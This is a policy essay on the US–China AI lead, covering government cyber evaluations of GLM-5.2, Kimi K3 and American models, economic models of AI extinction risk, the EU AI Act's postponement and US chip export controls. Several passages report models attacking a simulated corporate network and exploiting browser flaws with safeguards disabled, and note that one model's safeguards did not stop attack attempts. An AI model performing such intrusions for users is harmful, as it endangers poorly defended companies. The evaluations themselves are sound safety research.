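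AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a leading model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that was not among the leaders even at release. AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months is therefore effectively an estimate for GLM-5.2. That is still shorter than the six to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

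### Why the same lag can hide a growing gap

As in Bostrom's account of takeoff, a lead of a few months matters more when ability grows faster. If ability doubles every *d* months, a leader *L* months ahead is $2^{L/d}$ times as capable as the follower. A four-month lead is therefore a factor of 2 if ability doubles every four months and a factor of 16 if it doubles every month. A follower could match each new model exactly four months late and still fall further behind in ability.

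CAISI's scores allow a rough comparison of real models, with every 200 points tripling the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 13 times the odds. On a task that DeepSeek's model solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. American models had gained that much in about eight months. If they had been improving twice as fast, the same eight-month lag would have meant about 160 times the odds, so a lag in months doesn't measure the size of the capability gap. Nobody knows how to convert these odds into economic or military power.

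A sudden advance by the leaders can widen the gap in capability while the measured lag in time stays short. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, the same as an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already had 60.

The same thing seems to have happened in hacking. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI cautioned that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps.

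The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it clearly beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the best American models. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes also tested it on 41 security flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious possible result was for a model to run its own code on the target. Kimi K3 never did this, while the best American models did it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

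However, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its 10 attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done that before. A model far behind the leader can still be good enough to break into a small, poorly defended company, which may be all that matters to an attacker.

### What developers keep to themselves

All these comparisons depend on which models developers let other people test or use. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, business or competition, and that its estimate of the gap may therefore be too low. Its data include an AI mathematician, announced by Google DeepMind in May 2026, that is marked "unreleased" and has no score.

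If a leading developer uses a new model internally for two months before selling it, while a competitor publishes its own model as soon as training ends, a four-month lag in the public record is really a six-month lag. Government orders can also make a lead look smaller than it is. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, customers immediately lost access to the best American models, but Anthropic was just as able to build them as before.

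Private leads matter most for recursive self-improvement. A developer can use a model for AI research without selling it, so a self-reinforcing lead might not show up in public scores until months later. Keeping a model private can also slow competitors, some of which might otherwise train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation.

Safeguards can also leave customers with less capability than the developer has. AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability, but ordinary customers use versions with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a much more capable American model that refuses. The gap in what developers can do may be quite different from the gap in what the public can do, and a developer that is behind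 on the first may even be ahead on the second.

### Whether leads have started to compound

If AI systems were already doing enough research to make leads compound, the leaders should be improving faster and their leads should be growing.

The leaders seem to be improving faster. On Epoch's index, the top score rose by about 0.8 points a month between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and by 1.1 to 1.3 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, depending on the version of the index. But this could have happened without AI systems helping with the research, because developers were also spending more on compute and finding better training methods.

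In Sytsma's model, a technology lead reinforces itself only if the leader gains faster than its rivals copy, so faster progress by the leader is not enough on its own. The followers have been speeding up too. On Arena, closed models' lead over open-weight models grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026, but over a longer period the American lead over China on the same site shrank greatly. The lag in hacking ability narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, but the American models tested alongside Kimi K3 were well ahead of it. These results show no clear trend in either direction.

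AI systems can do long stretches of the programming that AI research requires. Epoch AI and METR, an American organisation that measures AI capabilities, built a benchmark called MirrorCode in which models work alone for up to several weeks to recreate existing programs from scratch. Some of the programs have tens of thousands of lines of code, and the best model has scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). But in these tasks, the existing program defines what the finished product should do. Much of the difficulty in research is deciding what to try and working out whether a promising result is real. A high score on MirrorCode therefore would not show how much faster a developer could discover new methods.

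A lead that had begun to compound would also be hard to recognise at first. DeepSeek V4 Pro was two months behind according to its developer, five months behind on AISI's short tasks and eight months behind in CAISI's tests. A lead could double from four months to eight and still fall within that range. To detect the change, evaluators would have to run the same private tests on successive models, including unreleased ones.

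## Growth against restraint: the European Union's delay and China's changes of course

If an AI lead began to compound, outsiders might take months to notice, so governments must decide how far to restrain AI before they know how fast it will improve. Restraint reduces growth and tax revenue, and other countries may gain both instead. Permitting AI brings whatever dangers it poses, and may also weaken a government's power to restrain it later. As AI companies get richer, they can lobby more, hospitals and tax offices come to depend on their products, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published.

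### How much danger growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asks how long a society should use an AI that makes it richer but might kill everyone. Consumption per person, meaning what people buy and use in a year, grows at rate *g* while the AI runs, and *δ* is the yearly chance that the AI ends humanity. After *T* years, consumption has risen from *c*<sub>0</sub> to $c_0e^{gT}$, and humanity has survived with probability $e^{-\delta T}$. Society should choose the *T* that makes expected well-being,

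$e^{-\delta T}u(c_0e^{gT})$

as large as possible. Here *u* is the well-being, or utility, of a person with that much consumption, and death counts as zero. All the growth and danger arrive at once in this simple version, so the "years" really measure how heavily society uses the AI.

The best point to stop is where

$v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$

The left side, *v*(*c*), is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* starts at roughly 6. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1%, one more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing something worth six times consumption. The expected loss is 6%, which is less than the gain, so society should continue. But *v* rises as people get richer, because being alive becomes worth more to them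 relative to further consumption, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the coefficient of risk aversion, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With today's consumption set to 1, *v* equals 6 + ln *c*, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown about 55-fold. If *γ* is 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so well-being is 6 today and can't exceed 7 however rich people become. *v* is then 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after a 57% rise in consumption.

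| Risk aversion, *γ* | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Cumulative risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 54.6 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so society shouldn't use the AI at all for any of the three values of *γ*. With logarithmic utility, the right amount of use falls from 40 years to none as the yearly risk rises from 1% to about 1.7%. No one can estimate the risk that precisely, and Jones calls his own two values "completely made up." The model is more useful for showing which disagreements matter than for setting policy.

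In a second version, society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the largest risk worth taking. If *γ* is 2, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10%. Even immediate infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being has an upper limit and ordinary growth would have brought people closer to it anyway. But if the AI brought 10% growth and also halved the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the largest acceptable risk would rise to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. People who expect AI to cure most diseases can therefore reasonably accept far more risk than people who expect it only to make them richer.

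*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result about wealth in a model where the danger increases with consumption. When risk aversion is above 1, society should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people would consider extinction worse and would accept less risk. He also notes that he leaves out safety research, which could make it worth waiting until AI is less dangerous.

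### Several governments, one risk

Jones's model has a single decision-maker. Under distributed control, each government decides for itself and may get most of the growth from its own AI while the whole world bears the risk.

Suppose two equally large states have the same preferences, with *γ* at 2. Each state's AI adds an extinction risk of 1% a year, for a total of 2%, and each state keeps all the growth from its own AI. A joint decision-maker would compare 10% growth with a 2% risk and use no AI. But each state acting alone compares 10% growth with the 1% risk it adds, and uses AI for 4.5 years. The table extends Jones's rule to other numbers of states.

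| Equal states deciding separately | Total risk of 1% a year | Total risk of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 years, 4% cumulative risk | No use |
| 2 | 11 years, 10% | 4.5 years, 9% |
| 10 | 27 years, 23% | 20 years, 33% |

In the example with two states and a 2% risk, expected well-being is 6.00 for each state if neither uses AI and 5.81 if both do. If only one uses AI, it gets 6.08 and the other gets 5.73. The states face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by using AI whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had used it.

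The result depends on who receives the growth. If the benefits of each state's AI spread as evenly as the danger, states deciding separately would make the same choice as states deciding together. Selling AI services abroad might therefore reduce the incentive to race, although it would also spread the capability. Rivalry for power increases that incentive. A government that fears a stronger rival would lose relative power as well as growth by stopping, so it has a reason to continue even when the growth isn't worth the risk.

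Restraint by one state may also reduce the danger less than it does in the example. If one careless developer anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, and some state will always allow such a developer to operate, the other states give up growth without becoming safer.

Rich and poor countries might also disagree on when to stop. Jones points out that people who consume little gain more from growth and would accept larger risks. At a 2% yearly risk, a single decision-maker with American living standards and *γ* at 2 would use no AI, while one with the same preferences but a quarter of American consumption would use it for about 12 years. A treaty would therefore probably have to offer poorer countries a share of the gains as well as protection from the danger.

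### Waiting to learn

Jones's model assumes that society knows the risk exactly, but a real government usually doesn't and can learn more over time. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) modelled a technology spreading through several sectors of an economy while society learns how much harm it does. They found that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. Jones summarises their work as showing that delaying adoption can be best when the harm is partly irreversible.

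Suppose AI in hospitals is worth 10 a year if it is safe and loses 20 a year if it is harmful. The chance that it is harmful is one in five, and research will settle the question within a year. If hospitals can stop using the AI at the end of that year, starting now rather than waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If they depend on it by then and need ten years to remove it, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 200 = −32.

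Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster growth in the technology's productivity can be a reason for slower adoption. If the possible damage grows with productivity, a faster-improving technology can do more harm before anyone understands it. The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* adds the condition that the damage must be large. Unregulated companies adopt the technology inefficiently because they don't bear all the harm. A single rule for every sector helps but usually isn't enough to correct this.

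Losing the power to restrain AI is itself an irreversible harm. A government that expects to have less control over developers in five years should therefore be more cautious than the immediate danger alone would justify. However, waiting is useful only if someone researches the danger in the meantime, and a state that slows down alone may learn about the danger from its rivals' accidents.

### What the European Union postponed and what it kept

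The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, setting different rules for different uses of AI. The strictest rules short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, judge creditworthiness or control parts of medical devices. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, maintain quality controls and show that the system meets the law's standards before they sell it. The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs.

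In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable with the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that postponement was only part of the result.

| Part of the AI Act | Start date | Change made in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | February 2025 | Two new bans from 2 December 2026 |
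| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | No delay |
| Telling users about AI and marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Generative systems already on sale got until 2 December 2026 to add the marking |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | Postponed from August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 | Postponed from August 2027 |

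The law's preamble gives practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and member states were late in designating the national authorities that would supervise those companies. According to the trade publication Forkast, only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their authorities by June 2026. The European Commission, which proposed the change, warned that going ahead without standards and authorities would raise costs and slow innovation. These reasons are fair, since companies can't easily show compliance without standards. But the governments that had failed to appoint regulators then voted to give companies more time, so their lateness helped to justify weaker protection for the public.

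The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so slow standards bodies cannot delay the rules indefinitely, although legislators could still vote to postpone them again.

Supporters of the original timetable have good reasons to object. People rejected for a job or a loan by an automated system must wait 16 more months for these protections. Some may never get them, because the Act exempts a system if one unit of the same type was lawfully on the market before the start date and its design doesn't change significantly afterwards. (Systems meant for public authorities are an exception.) A longer delay lets companies qualify more systems for this exemption. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument supports the opposite order, in which a government restricts a technology while it learns and loosens the rules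 later.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement. Some advisers worry more about growth. A draft industrial strategy that the Commission's president received in November warned that Europe could fall further behind in AI unless it acted immediately, according to *Κομισιόν* (2026), a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis.

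The delay affects how businesses use AI much more than it affects the development of frontier models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Omnibus did not postpone those duties.

The European Commission's power to enforce the EU's rules for AI models began on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the European market, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November, the Commission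 was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office more power over some finished AI systems, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained the underlying model. The Office's inspectors can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and temporarily seal rooms. If a company doesn't cooperate, the Office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

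The two new bans cover AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Violations can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Legislators were evidently willing to restrain AI when the harm was obvious, the victims were easy to picture and the lost business was small. Frontier capability is harder to restrain because it meets none of these conditions.

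The EU has considerable powers over frontier models, but they don't let it direct the leading developers. Nearly all of them train their models elsewhere, and a ban from the European market would not stop an American developer from building a more capable model for everyone else. A ban would also leave European businesses without that model, and the more they depend on it, the more the ban would hurt the EU. The threat of a ban is most effective when a developer can meet the Commission's demands cheaply and has many European customers to lose.

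### China's crackdown on technology companies and its easing

China has both frontier developers and a government with much stronger powers over companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The following April, they fined its affiliate, the online retailer Alibaba, 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market position. Later that year, they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it sold shares in New York. The government also barred companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit and limited most children's online gaming to three hours a week.

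The crackdown showed that the Chinese state could discipline its largest private companies quickly. Technology shares fell sharply and investors became wary of Chinese companies. The crackdown also hurt growth, though it is hard to say by how much because pandemic lockdowns and a property slump were damaging the economy at the same time. In 2022 Chinese leaders began to promise support for internet platforms. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant nearly $1 billion and said the platforms had corrected most of the problems in their financial businesses. Xi Jinping met Ant's founder, Jack Ma, and other entrepreneurs in February 2025, when the government wanted private companies to help China compete in AI.

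The reversal fits the choice Jones describes, because growth became more valuable to the government as the economy weakened. But the government did not necessarily give up its power. Regulators had forced companies to reorganise, and executives had learned how quickly the state could act. Holding back may have been less risky for the government after 2022, partly because companies had become more careful.

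### China's rules for generative AI and human-like services

As the crackdown eased, China added rules for particular kinds of AI. Since March 2022, providers of recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion have had to file details with the authorities and carry out safety assessments, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by 解, 任 and 周 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun. Rules for synthetic media followed in January 2023.

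In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI. The draft would have made providers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer working with billions of web pages could guarantee. The final version, in force since August 2023, requires them to take effective measures to improve the data. It also exempts research and products that developers don't offer to the public in China. A Chinese company can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without being subject to the rules.

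The next major set of rules covers AI companions. In 2025 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, called for faster development of companion apps, according to *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026). That December the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft restrictions on them, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025). The draft covered any service that imitated a human personality and interacted emotionally with people. The final rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover only services whose emotional interaction is ongoing. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

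Providers may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors. They must remind users who show signs of addiction of the time every two hours, and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user seems to be at risk of suicide. A provider needs a safety assessment before launch and another when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The rules also forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the socialist system.

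The largest fine under the rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is tiny compared with the EU's penalties. But the authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a provider to end the service, and app stores must check that a companion app has completed its assessment before listing it. For a company with millions of users, losing the service would be far worse than the fine.

Once again, the final rules did not cover many of the products most useful to the economy. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists "healthy development" among their official aims, alongside national security and the public interest. The government seems to have looked for a way to restrict intimate chatbots without holding back office software.

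### Whether China combines control with growth

There is a serious case that control and growth can go together. From 2022, China added one set of AI rules after another, including compulsory filings and content checks, yet its developers still closed much of the American lead in Arena's votes and came to dominate the top group of open-weight models.

China's rules may still have slowed its AI development. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Chinese developers had advantages, such as a large supply of engineers and the chance to learn from American models, but American limits on chip sales held them back, so it is very hard to separate the effects of Chinese regulation from everything else.

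A bigger problem is that China's AI rules mostly control services and speech. *China's new AI rules*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the earlier rules as focused on content safety, algorithms and data protection. A chatbot can refuse to discuss the 1989 protests in Tiananmen Square and still be excellent at programming. Filtering what a model tells the public costs some money and perhaps makes the model a little less useful, but it doesn't require the developer to build a less capable one. Jones's choice is about dangers that grow with capability, and restraint aimed at those dangers would probably reduce growth more.

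China's State Council backed open-source AI in its 2025 plan. Open-weight models help Chinese companies find users abroad and give other countries an alternative to American suppliers, but they leave Chinese regulators with little power over how people use them. A programmer in Brazil can build a companion app on one without filing anything with Chinese regulators, and copies of the model would stay in use even if it later turned out to be dangerous.

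The Chinese government still has an advantage over most others if it decides that restraint is necessary. A state that can block a giant share sale at two days' notice could probably stop a training run in a large data centre. It is much less certain that the government would want to, because it has loosened its demands several times when they threatened growth, and stopping alone would give the United States a longer lead. A real test of its willingness would be an order to withhold a commercially valuable model because of the model's capabilities, kept in force while American companies were selling something similar.

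## United States export controls on AI chips

The United States has already passed up valuable sales to restrain AI development, though in China rather than at home. Since October 2022 it has limited which AI chips companies may sell in China. It has also relaxed those limits several times, in exchange for money, rare-earth magnets or a better chance of keeping Chinese customers.

### Why chips are the easiest part of AI to restrict

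Customs officers can stop a chip at a port, which makes chips easier to control than researchers, who can move abroad, or model files, which anyone can copy. Regulators also have few companies to watch, chiefly Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the three big memory makers. Chip factories need equipment from firms such as Tokyo Electron in Japan, and designers need specialised software, much of it American. China would have to replace all of these suppliers to make competitive chips on its own.

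Several companies that make advanced chips and chipmaking tools are foreign, so the United States regulates them indirectly. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made abroad can need an American export licence if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. The Commerce Department applied the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020 and later to advanced chips and chipmaking tools more widely, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, uses American equipment, so American officials can decide which Chinese customers it may supply.

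For years they made little use of this power. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014, when China adopted a national plan for its chip industry, to $6.8 billion in 2021.

### From a ban to a bargaining chip

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100, and of the tools for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower connections between chips. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A year later the department changed its limits to count a chip's total processing performance and its performance relative to its size, which ruled out the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but fast memory, making it suited to running models rather than training them.

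In December 2024 the Biden administration expanded its controls to cover the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and added 140 companies to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to buy controlled American technology. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world.

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but it also restricted exports of the H20 and chip-design software to China that spring. In July it lifted the software restriction after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms. In August it let Nvidia sell the H20, and AMD a comparable chip, in exchange for 15% of the proceeds. China's control over magnet exports gave it leverage too, so neither government could dictate terms.

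In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25% of the sales revenue. The H200 performs about six times as well as the H20. By the Commerce Department's measure it matches the H100, which the department had restricted three years earlier, though Nvidia had since released a newer generation, Blackwell. Officials seem to have hoped that selling older chips would slow China's efforts to make its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Eastland describes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* how Nvidia also lobbied hard and, with White House support, got Congress to drop the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers first claim on AI chips.

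The US government collects the 25% as an import tariff, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids fees "in connection with" licence applications. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and sends them to the United States, where the government charges the tariff on arrival and a laboratory tests the chips before they go on to China.

The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds it debatable whether the chip tariff is legal. The tariff exempts most or all chips for use in the United States, so it looks like a charge on exports. But the courts may never rule on it, because the companies that pay it could lose their export licences if they sued and won.

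Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department judges each application to export Nvidia's H200 chips to China separately instead of presuming that it will refuse. Sellers must show that the exports won't reduce supply to American customers and that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). An Nvidia lawyer told a congressional committee that the department had shared a draft of the rule with Nvidia, which passed back edits from the Chinese buyers Alibaba and ByteDance, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). It isn't clear whether the department accepted any of the edits.

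### Licences for 880,000 chips and very few deliveries

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published export licensing records in November 2026. Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, and the Commerce Department approved 879,868 of them (Mathur, 2026, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. As of 11 May 2026, sellers had shipped none of the approved chips (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

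If each approved chip has about the computing power of one H100, the approvals covered roughly as much computing capacity as Epoch AI expects from Huawei's entire output in 2026. Nvidia planned to charge about $27,000 per H200, according to ServerNews' *Потребность китайских компаний в H200 в несколько раз выше запасов NVIDIA*. At that price the approved chips would have cost about $24 billion, and the American government's share would have been about $6 billion.

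Most of that money never arrived, largely because the Chinese government told companies to pause their purchases in early 2026 and later approved them one at a time. That summer, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. A quarter of the price of those 20,000 chips is about $135 million. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Its share of the Chinese market had already fallen from 95% to zero after the H20 restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*.

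The Chinese government had good reasons to hold back from H200 purchases. Huawei may lose a sale whenever a Chinese company buys an H200, and the United States had changed its policy on which chips could be sold to China three times in 2025 alone. The American plan could work only if Chinese companies depended on Nvidia, but each new restriction gave them another reason to avoid that dependence.

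### Closing the rental gap

Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in other countries. A 2023 rule barred exports of these chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not specify whether renting counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

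An interim rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit applies to each data centre or group of linked data centres, and covers both existing and new chips. Operators who already exceed it have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American-owned and the seller reports the shipment.

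Chinese companies may still be able to rent a few hundred chips in each of several unconnected data centres. That could be enough to run models for users, but it would be a poor way to train a frontier model, because the chips in a training run must exchange data constantly.

The new rule may not survive a court challenge. The Commerce Department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, since the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked that power. The department now claims that such rentals have been illegal since 2023. Unusually, the announcement by its Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence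 Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

The rule extended the government's control over chips, but it also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export control classification for the weights of advanced closed models.

### What Congress may add

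In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026), but it did not become law. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven Southeast Asian companies to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer. Megaspeed was already under investigation for smuggling chips, and denies wrongdoing.

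Both parties then pushed to attach chip controls to the annual defence authorisation act. By 4 December 2026 the leaders of the House and Senate, and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include three bills, Eastland reports:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.
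- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sold abroad, or to monitor stocks of them.
- The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. If negotiations failed to bring them into line, the United States would impose controls on their companies itself. Lawmakers softened a ban on servicing restricted machines already in China, so that companies would need permission instead.

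None of the three was law on 4 December. Congress still had to pass the defence act, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), expects Trump to sign because he wants the defence spending. A separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the Commerce Department clear authority over rented computing.

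The length of the Blackwell ban kept changing. The committee's January version set a minimum of two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Lau and colleagues describe a November draft that made the ban permanent, and Eastland's later report gives a minimum of 18 months. With an 18-month minimum, a president could be free to trade Blackwell chips by the middle of 2028.

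### Whether the controls preserve a lead

Supporters can point to a shortage of chips in China. In a leaked transcript from May 2026, DeepSeek's founder told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000. He estimated that Huawei could make about 750,000 chips that year for all of China's AI companies, and he expected the shortage to last about three years. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is twice as high, though the founder and Epoch may count chips differently.

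The quality of Chinese chips is also a problem. DeepSeek repeatedly failed to train its R2 model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia's, according to Tom's Hardware, though Zhipu reportedly trained GLM-5 entirely on Huawei hardware. The shortage of chips probably matters more than their quality. A cluster of 10,000 H200s is about the size developers used for GPT-4's generation of models, while American developers now use more than 100,000 chips at once.

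Export licences record who bought the chips and how many, but not always where the chips end up. Prosecutors broke up a network that had trafficked more than $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and the Financial Times found that over $1 billion worth had reached China through the black market, according to Republic World's *Trump’s Approval of Nvidia’s Advanced AI Chip Sales to China* (2025). Investigators recently found Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, in a data centre used by China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had ended up in China.

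Still, $1 billion would buy only about 30,000 H200s at black-market prices, and the Commerce Department approved nearly 30 times that many in six months. Even if actual smuggling is several times larger, the government's decisions could change China's supply far more than smugglers have. The black-market price was also less than 20% above Nvidia's planned price for licensed H200s, which suggests that determined buyers could find the chips without much difficulty.

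Tracking the location of chips would make smuggling harder and might one day help inspectors verify a treaty. Nvidia and other companies had called it untested and possibly infeasible, but in late November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software.

### Whether the controls create a rival

The opposing argument is that export controls end the concentration of chip supply that makes them possible. If Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they buy from Huawei, which uses the money and experience to improve its chips. Once Huawei's chips are good enough, China no longer needs American ones, and Huawei can sell to other countries too. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls have made limited progress in constraining China's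 chip and AI development but have "clearly accelerated" its drive for self-reliance.

Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, estimates that Chinese chips and tools are one to two generations behind the best Western ones, and warns that the United States will lose leverage as the two industries separate. He also says that China's best models went from being 12–14 months behind to two or three months behind while the controls were tightening. His figure is among the estimates most favorable to China. The American government's testers put DeepSeek's best model eight months behind in April 2026. Even so, Chinese developers caught up considerably despite the controls.

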